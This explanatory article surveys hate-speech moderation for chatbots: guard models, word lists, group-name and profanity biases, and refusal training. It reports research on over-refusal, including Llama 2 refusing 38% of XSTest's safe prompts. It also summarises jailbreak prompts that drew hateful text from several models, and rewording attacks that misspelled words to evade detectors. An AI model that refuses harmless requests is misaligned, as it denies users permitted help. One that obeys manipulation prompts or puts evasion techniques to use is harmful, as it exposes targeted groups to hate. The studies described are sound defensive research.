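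These models start from a language model that has already learned a great deal about the world, but they can still miss meanings that only specialists know. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" when valuing assets. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, and hiding one can mislead investors. Their guard model, trained on such terms, beat a leading general one by up to 8.9% on specialised prompts. The test mostly covered financial, medical and legal harm, but racist dog-whistles are difficult for the same reason, since they too are ordinary words with a second meaning for insiders.

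A fixed list of categories can be coarse. Qwen3Guard has nine, and one of them, "Unethical Acts", covers hate speech, stereotypes and discrimination along with insults, defamation and extremism. A company that wanted to block racism but allow rude jokes could not do so using this label alone.

The model offers some choice about strictness because, besides "safe" and "unsafe", it has a "controversial" label for content that is safe under some reasonable policies and unsafe under others. To find such content, the Qwen Team trained a strict model and a lenient one by varying the share of safe examples, then marked the messages on which the two models disagreed. A company can treat controversial messages as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode), which works much like having two thresholds.

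Whether strict or loose mode scores higher depends on the benchmark. The largest Qwen3Guard model scored an F1 of 0.914 in strict mode and 0.760 in loose mode on the Aegis benchmark, but 0.688 in strict mode and 0.813 in loose mode on OpenAI's moderation set. The people who labelled the two sets had different thresholds for what counts as harmful. Zaratiana and colleagues used only the strict scores when they compared Qwen3Guard with GLiGuard. Using the loose score for OpenAI's set alone would have raised Qwen3Guard's average from 0.887 to about 0.91.

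A larger model is not always more accurate. The smallest Qwen3Guard has 0.6 billion parameters and averages about 0.85 in strict mode over seven sets of English prompts. Llama Guard 4 has 20 times as many parameters and averages 0.76. Both models learned their categories from labelled examples, so a company that wants a substantially different policy needs new examples and more training.

### Models that read the policy

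A third design takes the company's written policy as input, along with the content to be judged. OpenAI released two open-weight models of this kind, gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, in October 2025. Both write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. A company could state in its policy that quoting a slur to report abuse is allowed, and change that rule the next day without retraining the model. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) offers prewritten policies that developers can supply to these models.

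OpenAI developed the method in an internal tool called Safety Reasoner, which it trained by rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. The reasoning takes a lot of computing, up to 16% of OpenAI's total in some recent launches. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers with high recall first pick out the relevant content, and Safety Reasoner examines only that.

OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tested the models on several policies at once and counted an answer as correct only if it was right under every one. The larger gpt-oss-safeguard was correct 46.3% of the time, the internal Safety Reasoner 52.2%, and GPT-5, a much larger general model, 43.2%. OpenAI says that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. It also warns that the model's written reasoning may contain invented content, including rules that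 are not in the policy. Moderators should therefore check even plausible explanations against the policy.

Roblox, a gaming platform with many young users, built Roblox Guard 1.0 on a Meta language model with 8 billion parameters. Nandwana, Lim and colleagues trained it on about 384,000 examples from sources with different sets of categories, so that it would learn to apply whichever set appeared in its input (*Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models*, 2025). About two-thirds of the examples included written reasoning, but in use the model gives only a short verdict. A typical check took about 870 milliseconds.

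Roblox's own test contains 2,872 exchanges, which its policy experts labelled under the company's rules. The exchanges cover topics from violence to advertising, and only 85 involve discrimination, slurs or hate speech. Roblox Guard scored an F1 of 0.796. Llama Guard 3 scored 0.035, probably because its fixed categories don't cover many of Roblox's rules.

The training data explains most of Roblox Guard's success on that test. Nandwana and colleagues trained another version without their artificial examples, many of which were generated from Roblox's policy, and F1 fell from 0.796 to 0.203. If the model could apply any policy just by reading it, removing those examples should have lowered the score much less. Leaving out the written reasoning slightly raised the score on this test, to 0.823, but lowered scores on several others.

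Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, tested how well models apply an unfamiliar policy. They used 1,000 artificial conversations in ten areas, including discrimination, and wrote three policies for each. The easiest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, and the hardest used invented terminology. A model had to name exactly the rules that the conversation broke, usually five to seven.

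| Share of cases with every broken rule correctly named | Independent rules | Exceptions and conditions | Invented terminology |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

This standard is stricter than most companies need, since one broken rule is enough reason to block a reply. The middle row is the most useful for a company writing a policy. When the researchers asked about a single rule and included the relevant exceptions, gpt-oss-safeguard's score on the second level rose from 2.0% to 42.3%. Much of its difficulty therefore comes from working through a long policy. A company can reduce that difficulty by splitting the policy up, but it then has to pay for a separate check of each rule.

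GPT-5.5 also sometimes matched a keyword in the conversation to a rule without checking who was speaking or whether the claim was being denied, and treated claims that the chatbot had quoted or rejected as claims the chatbot endorsed. This matters for racist content because a guard model that makes this mistake will flag counter-speech. AI models wrote the test's conversations and policies and labelled the answers, but human experts agreed with more than 90% of the labels they checked.

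Most later models of this kind try to reduce the computation needed. *LPG* (2026) tries to combine careful reading of a long policy with a quick answer by compressing the reasoning into internal numbers instead of written text. *SingGuard* (2026) has a fast mode that gives a label directly, a slow mode that works through the policy rule by rule, and a hybrid mode that stops early when the first answer has high confidence. Two projects are named AdaGuard. The *AdaGuard* (2026) published in September checks the behaviour of AI agents and names the rules they broke. The *AdaGuard* (2026) published in October has 4 billion parameters and learns when a policy needs written reasoning and when the model can answer at once. Its overall F1 of 0.903 was within 0.002 of the score of the smaller of the two gpt-oss-safeguard models, which has five times as many parameters.

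| | Small encoder | Guard model with fixed categories | Model that reads a policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | GLiGuard | Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard | Roblox Guard 1.0, gpt-oss-safeguard |
| Input | Text and a menu of labels | Conversation and standard categories | Content and the company's own policy |
| Output | A score for every label | A written label and category | A written verdict, sometimes with reasoning |
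| Time per check | 26 to 73 ms | About 420 to 490 ms for the largest Qwen3Guard | About 870 ms for Roblox Guard, on different hardware |
| To change the policy | Label new examples and retrain | Label new examples and retrain | Edit the text and test again |

GLiGuard's labels are also part of its input, but its developers have tested it only with the questions and categories from its training and leave other sets of labels to future work. It is therefore not in the last column.

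### Combining a list with a classifier

A company can let either a list or a classifier trigger a block, or require both to agree. Suppose the list contains only "skerrel" and the imaginary classifier has a threshold of 0.75. On the six messages above, the list flags three and the classifier two. If either is enough, the system flags four messages, two of them hateful, so precision is 50% and recall is 67%. If both must agree, it flags only "Every skerrel should leave the country", so precision is 100% and recall is 33%. The classifier does better alone because "skerrel" has many harmless uses. A company can measure how often each word is used harmfully to decide which words to block.

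Fei, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *EGS*, did so for the Educational Guardrail System, which protects chatbots for school pupils. They began with about 20,000 keywords and a collection of safe and unsafe messages. For each keyword w, let a and b be the numbers of unsafe messages with and without it, and c and d the numbers of safe messages with and without it. The keyword's risk score is a smoothed odds ratio:

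S(w) = [(a + α) ÷ (b + α)] ÷ [(c + α) ÷ (d + α)]

The constant α, usually 1, prevents division by zero when a keyword never appears in a safe message. Suppose that "skerrel" appears in 99 of 1,000 unsafe messages and in 4 of 1,000 safe ones. Then

S = (100 ÷ 902) ÷ (5 ÷ 997) ≈ 22.1

The odds of finding "skerrel" are about 22 times higher in an unsafe message than in a safe one. If "Velmari" appears in 49 unsafe messages and 39 safe ones, its score is only about 1.3. These scores depend on which messages were collected. If the safe messages came from a fishing forum, "skerrel" would score far lower.

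Fei and colleagues ranked the keywords by this score and tried several cut-offs. The top 5% gave the best F1. Experts then removed some terms and added others, which left a list of 350 severe keywords. Their review was needed because a term can score high without being harmful in itself. For example, "hate speech" scored high, but pupils also use it in questions such as how free speech differs from hate speech.

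The system immediately blocks a message that contains a severe keyword. The thousands of moderate keywords take effect only after a semantic classifier, a small encoder like GLiGuard, has checked the context. The classifier also looks for metaphors, irony and substituted words that the list would miss. It blocks a message that scores above 0.92 and passes one that scores 0.04 or less. The researchers chose these thresholds by trying 100 values for each and keeping the pair with the best F1.

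Messages between the two thresholds go to a small language model, which sorts them into categories such as bullying and hate. The system then adds instructions for that category to the chatbot's input. For bullying and hate, the instructions are to reject the hateful statement firmly but respond to the anger or hurt that may have prompted it. A pupil who repeats a stereotype can therefore get an explanation instead of having the message blocked. Another classifier checks the reply in chunks of 512 tokens and stops it if any chunk looks harmful.

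The semantic classifier scores each sentence separately and uses the highest score for the whole message. This makes it harder to hide a hateful sentence among friendly ones, a trick that worked on the early detectors that Gröndahl and colleagues tested. Scoring sentences separately also removes context that a victim may need. For example, the classifier scores "A man on the bus called me a skerrel" without considering "Can I report him?" in the same message.

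The system scored an F1 of 0.894 on ToxicChat, a set of real requests to a chatbot, while Qwen3Guard scored 0.608. The Qwen Team reports 0.828 for Qwen3Guard in loose mode, so the choice of mode may account for much of the difference. Qwen3Guard did better on XSTest, which includes harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, scoring 0.951 to the system's 0.904. Fei and colleagues attribute their system's lower score to deliberate caution with children.

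These figures don't measure the word list's separate contribution, because the researchers switched the list and the semantic classifier on and off together. They acknowledge that this combined stage may still struggle with new harmful expressions, several languages and deliberately disguised wording.

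## Whether hate speech classifiers judge meaning or react to words

A classifier that processes a whole message may still base its score on a few suspicious words. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) checked for this by running guard models and word lists on the same sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

They compared seven systems, four of which are filters that developers use to clean training data. Two of the filters are word lists: the shortened Hatebase that Davidson and colleagues published, which contains mainly racial and misogynist slurs, and the list of sexual words that removed so many harmless pages from C4. The other two, Dolma's and HateBERT, are small classifiers for toxic or hateful text. The other three systems are guard models of roughly 8 billion parameters each: Meta's Llama Guard 3, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard,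 and MD-Judge, which its developers introduced with a safety benchmark called SALAD-Bench.

### Agreement between guard models and word lists

Two systems that seldom flag anything will agree on most sentences, because both let nearly everything through. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (A − C) ÷ (1 − C)

A is the share of sentences on which the two systems give the same verdict. C is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each one flags a sentence. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If a list and a guard model each flag 100 of 1,000 sentences, then by chance both would flag 1% of the sentences and both would pass 81%, so C is 0.82. If they actually agree on 91%, kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The guard model then flags 55 of the 100 sentences that the list flags.

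Agreement (kappa) with the list of sexual words was 0.25 for Llama Guard and 0.50 for both MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard. Llama Guard's agreement with the other two guard models was only 0.34 and 0.30. MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard therefore agreed more closely with the word list than with Llama Guard.

Guard models can agree with a word list without reacting to the words themselves. Sexual words usually appear in sexual text, so a careful human moderator would also agree with the list fairly often. The guard models also flagged thousands of sentences that all four filters had passed. For example, all three flagged a sentence that accused the Democratic Party of using asylum to bring in large numbers of foreigners for a voter drive, although it contained no listed word.

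Hatebase is the more relevant list for racism, and every guard model agreed with it only weakly. This is hard to interpret because many uses of Hatebase terms are not hateful, so a good detector should often disagree with the list. The audit is therefore mainly evidence about sexual language.

### Which groups the guard models flag

Stranisci and colleagues also measured how often each system flagged sentences that mention particular groups. The table gives some of the largest differences.

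| Sentences that mention | List of sexual words | Llama Guard 3 | MD-Judge | Qwen3Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5% | 21.5% | 33.0% | 43.6% |
| Transgender people | 76.8% | 38.1% | 48.1% | 68.3% |
| Men | 47.3% | 19.4% | 31.3% | 42.1% |
| Women | 61.4% | 30.1% | 43.3% | 56.5% |
| Western Europe | 46.4% | 6.5% | 26.9% | 37.9% |
| Central America | 99.3% | 95.9% | 65.9% | 98.7% |

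These rates are so high because they cover only sentences that at least one of the four filters had already flagged. Almost every sentence about Central America was in the sample because it contained a sexual word, and Hatebase had flagged only 0.2% of these sentences. If many came from pages advertising sex, a guard model that classified them correctly would flag them too. Testing whether the region's name matters would have required putting another region's name in the same sentences. The table does show which regions lose the most text when a developer applies these systems to web text, whatever the cause.

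Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one from a model's training data. They would have kept 88.5% of the text that the filters flagged and 91.3% of the text that the guard models flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence describing the most compelling characters in a film or play, including an African-American drag queen.

The 91.3% can't be read as a chatbot's false positive rate, because the researchers deliberately chose more sentences on which the systems disagreed, and these are likely to include more mistakes than usual. The students also considered what would be lost by removing a sentence from training data, rather than whether a chatbot should say it. They gave the same answer 85% of the time, with a kappa of 0.46, so even this small group often disagreed about what to remove.

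### Swearing without hate, and hate without swearing

Editing a sentence can separate the effect of a word from the effect of its usual surroundings. Ye, Song and colleagues did this with swear words in *Profanity as a cue* (March 2026). They tested Perspective, Llama Guard 3 and four general language models on HateCheck, a collection of short English test sentences that Röttger and colleagues published in 2021. Each sentence tests a particular skill, such as recognising that "not" reverses a claim. Early detectors often failed on reclaimed slurs and counter-speech.

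Ye and colleagues added a swear word, aimed at no one, to the end of harmless sentences. Accuracy fell sharply across the models, and the larger models tended to lose more. When the researchers hid the swear words in harmless sentences that already contained them, accuracy rose, often to nearly 100%. Neither edit changed what the sentences said about any group, so the swear words themselves were causing false positives.

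Hiding the profanity in hateful sentences made every model miss more of them. This result is less clear, because in some sentences the hidden word was what made the sentence hateful, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that the edited sentence may no longer be hateful. Adding profanity to hateful sentences that had none made little difference to how the language models classified them.

Llama Guard 3's judgments changed least under these edits, which suggests that training on moderation helps a model ignore irrelevant swearing. Consistent judgments can still be wrong, however. Another test used REACT, a set of sentences in several languages with separate labels for hate and profanity. The hatred in this test concerns sexuality, nationality, language and victims of war, so it covers little of what most people mean by racism. The table compares three models with a hypothetical list of every swear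 word.

| REACT sentences | Swear-word list | Llama Guard 3 | Qwen 3 14B | Gemma 3 12B | Agreement between two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, no profanity | 0% | 58% | 74% | 77% | 92% |
| Hateful, with profanity | 100% | 80% | 90% | 96% | 95% |
| Harmless, no profanity | 100% | 97% | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Harmless, with profanity | 0% | 77% | 77% | 83% | 86% |

All three models do far better than the word list on the rows where words and meaning conflict. They still do worse on those rows than on the other two, so they respond to both words and meaning. Gemma comes within three points of human agreement on harmless swearing but falls 15 points short on hate expressed in clean language.

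Showing a model a few labelled examples before the test sentence helped it catch hate speech that contains no swearing, but sometimes made it less accurate on harmless swearing. With examples, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 caught 85% of this kind of hate speech instead of 64%, but its accuracy on harmless swearing fell from 88% to 72%. Lowering the threshold at which a classifier flags text would involve a similar trade-off.

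Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects and often made the smaller ones worse. The instructions may partly explain this, since they told the model to check for profanity before deciding whether the text was hateful.

### HateBench and machine-written hate

A company that checks its chatbot's replies needs a detector that works on text written by a language model. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2025) built *HATEBENCH* to test such detectors. They asked six language models to say something good, bad or neutral about 34 groups defined by race, religion, origin, gender, sexuality or disability. They sent each request once unchanged and once inside each of two known manipulation prompts, and repeated everything three times. After removing refusals, they had 7,838 texts, of which human labellers judged 3,641 hateful.

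TweetHate, an open-source classifier trained on tweets, was the best of eight detectors, with an F1 score of 0.864. OpenAI's moderation service scored 0.852 and Perspective 0.821. These scores are respectable, but they varied greatly depending on which model wrote the text. Perspective scored 0.878 on text from GPT-3.5 and 0.621 on text from GPT-4.

Swearing was again part of the reason. GPT-4 used profanity in 53% of its harmless texts, often to praise a group emphatically, compared with 17% for GPT-3.5. Perspective correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Shen and colleagues also replaced words one at a time to see which most affected the scores. "Gay" had the largest effect on all three detectors they examined, and "lesbian" and "whites" were also near the top. A group's name has to matter to some extent, because hate speech needs a target, but a name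 alone is not evidence of hostility.

*HateBench in the Era of Safer LLMs* (Becker, Jongen and colleagues, 2026) later repeated the study, running the detectors on the original texts, a new set from nine language models, and people's social media posts.

| Detector | Original study | Repeat on the same texts | New machine-written texts | Human-written posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TweetHate | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
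| OpenAI text-moderation (older) | 0.85 | 0.84 | – | – |
| OpenAI omni-moderation (newer) | – | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| LFTW | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Perspective | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.48 |
| HSBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Detoxify (Original) | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.58 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.47 |
| Detoxify (Unbiased) | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.59 |

The scores on the original texts stayed high. They are slightly inflated, because Becker and colleagues chose each detector's threshold to give the highest F1 on the test, which a company cannot do with messages it has not yet seen. Every detector did much worse on human posts. Some of that drop may only be because hate is rarer in those posts, but a company should not expect the scores on machine-written text to carry over to what its users type.

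The new thresholds also caused many false positives on text about gay people, including one that began "Gay people are awesome". The original study's results did not show this problem, so the choice of threshold seems to have caused it. The size of the problem is uncertain because Becker and colleagues report that Perspective flagged 595 texts about gay people, rightly or wrongly, but the original design could produce at most 324 texts about any one group.

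### An AI model as the judge

Becker and colleagues could not label 16,524 new texts by hand, so they used GPT-5-mini, a mid-sized OpenAI model. They gave it the United Nations' definition of hate speech and told it that profanity is not necessarily hateful. They first tested it on the original texts, which humans had already labelled. Its F1 score was 0.865, about the same as the best specialised detector's.

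GPT-5-mini's accuracy varied widely by group. F1 was 0.959 for text about Christians and 0.955 for Mormons, but 0.761 for Black people and 0.754 for Asian people. The share of hateful texts about each group explains little of this gap. In the new set, GPT-5-mini labelled 44% of the texts about Black people and 55% of those about Christians as hateful. If the error rates were equal, that difference would change F1 by only about 0.03. The new labels are therefore least reliable for some of the groups that matter most in a study of racism.

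GPT-5-mini labeled 748 texts hateful that people had judged harmless, and 270 texts harmless that people had judged hateful. Becker and colleagues point out that omni-moderation's high score of 0.89 on the new set may also be partly due to the use of GPT-5-mini as the judge, because OpenAI made both models.

The labels also gave a count of how much hate each model produced in 1,836 attempts.

| Model | Hateful texts in 2025 study | Hateful texts in 2026 study |
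|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1,079 | 455 |
| GPT-4 | 321 | 0 |
| Vicuna | 703 | 874 |
| Baichuan2 | 677 | 873 |
| Dolly2 | 551 | 857 |
| OPT | 310 | 742 |
| GPT-5-nano | – | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | – | 0 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | – | 1,253 |

The zeros, all from OpenAI models, are encouraging, but they cover only plain requests and two manipulation prompts that were already known when the first study appeared. A newer prompt might work better. Manipulation mattered a great deal for the other models, which produced 4,320 of their 5,054 hateful texts in response to requests placed inside one of the two prompts.

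The figures for the older open models give reason to doubt GPT-5-mini's labels. OPT's weights are the same in both studies, yet its count of texts labelled hateful more than doubled, and much of this apparent increase probably comes from the labelling. In 2025, human labellers set aside 703 of OPT's texts as refusals, while GPT-5-mini set aside 24. When Becker and colleagues checked 100 of OPT's new texts by hand, they disagreed with GPT-5-mini on 36, mostly because it had labelled harmless text hateful.

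### Rewording hate until a detector misses it

The later part of both studies tests whether rewording a text changes the verdict. Shen and colleagues took 120 hateful texts that three detectors had all caught, and used five programs to alter each text until a detector no longer flagged it. Some programs misspelled the most influential words, some replaced them with synonyms, and one paraphrased the whole text. The most effective program, which used synonyms, evaded each detector about 97% of the time.

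Becker and colleagues found that this overstated the weakness somewhat. OpenAI's detector had let through six of the 120 texts at the test's threshold before they were altered. With a fairly drawn sample, success rates were about six percentage points lower on average. They were also about five points lower against OpenAI's newer detector than against the older one. That gap was 13 points for the synonym program when it was not allowed to change words for the targeted group.

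Even so, simple misspellings got past the newer detector 71% of the time, or 67% on the fairer sample, and about 80% of the misspelled versions that got past it were just as hateful as the originals. A detector that judged only meaning would have classified those the same way as the originals.

In a hand check of ten paraphrases that had got past Perspective, five no longer attacked the same group and four were no longer hateful, so Perspective was right to pass those four. Most of the attack programs also needed more than 100 tries per text, and an ordinary user who rewords a sentence once would fail much more often.

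### Commercial services and the names of groups

Many companies buy moderation instead of building it. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to five commercial services during 2024. Their datasets included HateXplain, a set of short social media posts in which the hate is mostly explicit, and ToxiGen, a 2022 dataset that tests implicit hate. *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models* (Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar, 2026) describes ToxiGen as 274,000 machine-generated statements about 13 minority groups, designed to avoid slurs and profanity.

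| Service | Implicit hate missed (ToxiGen) | Harmless text flagged (ToxiGen) | Explicit hate missed (HateXplain) | Harmless text flagged (HateXplain) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 20% | 44% |
| Google | 36% | 39% | 4% | 77% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 10% | 61% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 6% | 9% | 41% |
| Perspective | 75% | 1% | 21% | 42% |

OpenAI's 33% miss rate is probably too low. Half of the ToxiGen sample was hateful, so the 70.3% accuracy that Hartmann and colleagues give for OpenAI would mean that it missed about 54% of the hateful texts. With that correction, four of the five services missed more than half of the implicit hate.

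Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful statements in ToxiGen, but a different threshold would have helped. Given one hateful and one harmless statement chosen at random, it would score the hateful one higher 83% of the time. Its scores therefore contained some information about implicit hate that was lost when they were converted to verdicts at that threshold.

Hartmann and colleagues tested the effect of a group's name by replacing a dominant group's name with a marginalised group's and leaving the rest of the sentence unchanged. In harmless sentences, the word "gay" raised the score by an average of 0.24 on a scale from 0 to 1. Words for Black people and women had comparatively small effects, and words for Latino people often lowered the score. OpenAI's service was the least affected overall.

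A classifier can easily learn to treat any mention of a marginalised group as a sign of hate. In HateXplain, 85% of the sentences that contained a neutral word for such a group were hateful. This habit causes false positives. Microsoft's service flagged a sentence saying that Latinos are not less intelligent than white Americans, and Amazon's flagged a report that Jews face more discrimination than any other religious group in the United States. A chatbot that used either service to check its output could block replies that counter racism.

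The way people write can affect a classifier's judgment, as can the names they mention. In 2019 Sap and colleagues showed that hate speech detectors tended to misjudge African American English as abusive. Some problems from that period have since become smaller. Hartmann and colleagues examined roughly 2,000 of the five services' mistakes and found that misspellings and negation accounted for few of them. Dialect accounted for 1% to 7% of false positives, depending on the service.

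General language models also have this problem. *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) found that four of them sometimes classified a text differently when researchers stated the speaker's ethnicity or suggested it through dialect. Such a change can be correct, because a reclaimed slur means something different when a member of the group uses it, but it is harder to justify when the speaker's identity doesn't affect the meaning.

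### Disagreement between systems

Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes of the University of Pennsylvania compared seven systems on 1.3 million artificial sentences. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *AI Platforms Are Inconsistent in Detecting Hate Speech*, they built the sentences from every combination of "all" or "some", a name for one of 125 groups, and a hateful phrase, sometimes with a call for exclusion or harm. The names included slurs and neutral terms. This design lets researchers change one part of a sentence at a time.

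The systems often gave opposite verdicts on the same sentence. They were more consistent about race, gender and sexual orientation than about education, class or personal interests. That pattern probably reflects policy as much as comprehension, since many definitions of hate speech cover race but not education. *xList-Hate* (2026) cites further comparisons to support the view that language models share no single, stable notion of hate speech.

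A smaller part of the test put slurs into friendly sentences of the form "All [slur] are great people." Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral's moderation service still treated the slur as harmful, while the others mostly based their judgments on the friendly sentiment. Neither response should count as a failure to understand. Calling people great does not make a slur polite, and a company may reasonably decide that its chatbot should never produce such a sentence. Unless a test of understanding is based on a policy stated in advance, its results will mix up systems that misread a sentence with systems that apply a different rule.

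### Hostile arguments in polite language

The hardest hate speech for a classifier to detect contains no slurs, swearing or openly hostile claims about what should happen to a group. Su, Inkpen and Japkowicz (2026) call this soft hate speech in *SoftHateBench*. It implies a hostile conclusion and leaves the reader to draw it.

Applied to the invented Velmari, their method works backwards from a hateful conclusion such as "The Velmari should be expelled." A program finds a general rule that would support it, for example that people should control whatever causes harm. It then looks for a premise that fits the rule, here that the Velmari harm the community. Finally it splits the premise into a widely shared belief and a specific claim:

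- Groups that increase crime harm the community.
- The Velmari increase crime in our town.

Only these two statements appear in the finished text. The program tries many versions and keeps those that lead most naturally to the conclusion. Su and colleagues produced 4,745 soft versions of real hateful posts, aimed at 28 groups defined by ethnicity, religion, migration, gender and other characteristics.

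Small classifiers, general language models and guard models all did worse on the soft versions than on the openly hateful ones. When the researchers supplied the missing steps of the argument, detection improved significantly. This suggests the systems could recognise the hateful conclusion once they had it, but often failed to work it out from the two statements.

The test is somewhat biased against the classifiers. The program discarded any version that failed an automatic safety filter, so at least one such filter had missed every text that remained. It is also unclear whether a company should block these texts. The second statement about the Velmari is a factual claim that could be true or false, and a chatbot might need to discuss it to correct it. Blocking every argument that could lead a reader to a hateful conclusion would also block much of the debate about crime and immigration.

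### Judging hate when it is rare

Most of these tests contain about as much hateful text as harmless text. Real conversations contain far less hate, and harmless swearing is much more common. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026), trained native speakers labeled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, chosen to represent eight languages. On average, 0.29% were hateful.

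No threshold gave the detectors both high precision and high recall. GPT-5.1, which gave a verdict without a score, caught much of the hate but had very low precision. The main cause of low precision was again offensive language that attacked no protected group. Tweets with such language made up 38% of those with the highest scores. Tweets that quoted hate to discuss it also caused mistakes.

The detectors were much better at ranking. About half of the hateful tweets were among the 3.2% with the highest scores, so hate was roughly 16 times as common there as in the whole sample. But only 0.29% of the whole sample was hateful, so precision in the high-scoring group was still below 5%. A social network can have people review those tweets in order of score, but a chatbot has to decide within seconds, usually without a person. If it refused everything in that group, at least 19 of every 20 refusals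 would be mistakes. The proportions will differ for chatbots, whose users write different things from people on Twitter.

### Varying words and meaning separately

Hateful texts usually contain hateful words, so a classifier that reacts only to words can score high on an ordinary benchmark without judging meaning. A test of whether a classifier judges meaning has to include both hateful and harmless texts, each with and without hateful words.

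| | Contains the slur | Does not contain the slur |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful | Every skerrel should leave the country. | Explain why the Velmari are born thieves. |
| Harmless | A man on the bus called me a skerrel. Can I report him? | When did the Velmari settle on the coast? |

A list containing "skerrel" gets two of the four messages right, so its accuracy is 50%, but it would never get a whole set right. Counting only complete sets therefore separates systems that respond to meaning from systems that respond to a word. The standard is also strict, since a classifier that is right 80% of the time on each message, with independent mistakes, gets only 0.8⁴, or 41%, of the sets completely right.

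The REACT results give only a rough idea of how current models would perform, because the sentences in that test are not matched in fours. Multiplying each model's four accuracies gives about 60% for Gemma 3 and 35% for Llama Guard 3. The same calculation for agreement between two people gives 72%, which is a more realistic target than 100%.

A full test would vary more than the presence of one word. The classifier's verdict should stay the same when a tester misspells the slur, adds an irrelevant swear word, rewrites the sentence in another dialect or replaces the Velmari with another people. It should change when the tester turns an assertion into a quotation that the speaker rejects, even if almost every word stays the same. The labels should come from people who have agreed on a written policy. Results should be reported separately for each group, since an average can hide a difference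 as large as the one between GPT-5-mini's scores for Christians and for Black people.

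## Training the model itself to recognise racism

A company can also train the chatbot itself to decline racist requests, so that no outside filter has to catch them. This can work very well against open hate. In the repeat of HateBench, GPT-4 and two newer OpenAI models produced no hateful text in response to plain requests or to two old manipulation prompts. These results don't show whether the models learned what makes a request racist or only what racist requests tend to sound like. A model that learned only how they sound might refuse to help a victim report a slur.

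### How a model learns to refuse

Refusal training usually begins with examples that pair a request with a good reply. For "Explain why the Velmari are born thieves", the reply might be "I can't help with that." The training software adjusts the model's weights to make each token of that reply more probable, using the same kind of penalty that is used to train a classifier.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita, 2026) cites earlier research that found the first few tokens of a reply matter most. A reply that starts with an apology will probably continue as a refusal. Older models often refused in stock phrases. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), 72% of the 144 refusals in which GPT-4o gave no reason were identical. The paper also found that newer models vary their wording more and tend to explain their refusals.

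Reinforcement learning then rewards good replies and penalises bad ones, and the sizes of the penalties affect how cautious the model becomes. Suppose that a needless refusal costs 1 point and a harmful answer costs 9. If the chance that a request is harmful is h, refusing costs 1 − h on average and answering costs 9h. Refusing is the cheaper choice when

9h > 1 − h, or h > 0.1

A model that has learned these penalties perfectly will refuse a request that is 85% likely to be harmless. Some over-refusal therefore comes from the developer's choice of penalties and would occur even if the model interpreted every request correctly.

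A model can also refuse harmless requests because it misreads them. If its training pairs "skerrel" only with refusals, it can learn, as a classifier can, to refuse whenever the word appears. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. Strengthening a model's training against harmful requests can also make it refuse harmless questions like this more often.

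### Measuring the effect of single words

Zhang and colleagues measured how strongly individual words push a model towards refusing. They took 24 pairs of words, each with one alarming word and one neutral word, such as "bomb" and "garden", and appended each word to 96 prompts. They recorded the model's internal activations just before it began its reply, then subtracted the activations for the neutral word from those for the alarming one. The differences were similar for most of the alarming words. Adding more of this shared pattern to the activations made all eight models in the study refuse more often, so the pattern helps to cause refusals.

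The researchers then used the pattern to rank 71,583 words for one model, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-4B. Slurs came near the top, along with sexual terms and words for violent crime. They also appended ten top-ranking words to 20 harmless prompts that the model had almost never refused. Refusals rose by 37 percentage points more than with neutral words. In nearly all these refusals, the model treated the stray word as part of the request.

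A word list would have blocked all of those prompts, so the trained model was less rigid than a list. Its reactions also depended on context. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the ranking with different harmless prompts, "bomb" fell from the 97th percentile to the 70th. They also took harmless prompts that the models refused and replaced one influential word with a milder synonym, which lowered refusals by 3 to 28 points depending on the model. Replacing an unimportant word changed refusals by at most 2 points. The prompts resembled requests for many kinds of harm, not only racism, and all eight models were open-weight, with 27 billion parameters or fewer.

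### Tests of over-refusal

The best-known early test of over-refusal is XSTest, released in 2023 by Röttger and colleagues, who also created HateCheck. It has 250 safe prompts that sound dangerous and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. Two of its ten types of safe prompt involve discrimination. One covers real discrimination against invented groups, and the other covers nonsensical discrimination against real groups. Meta's Llama 2, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of the safe prompts and partly refused another 22%.

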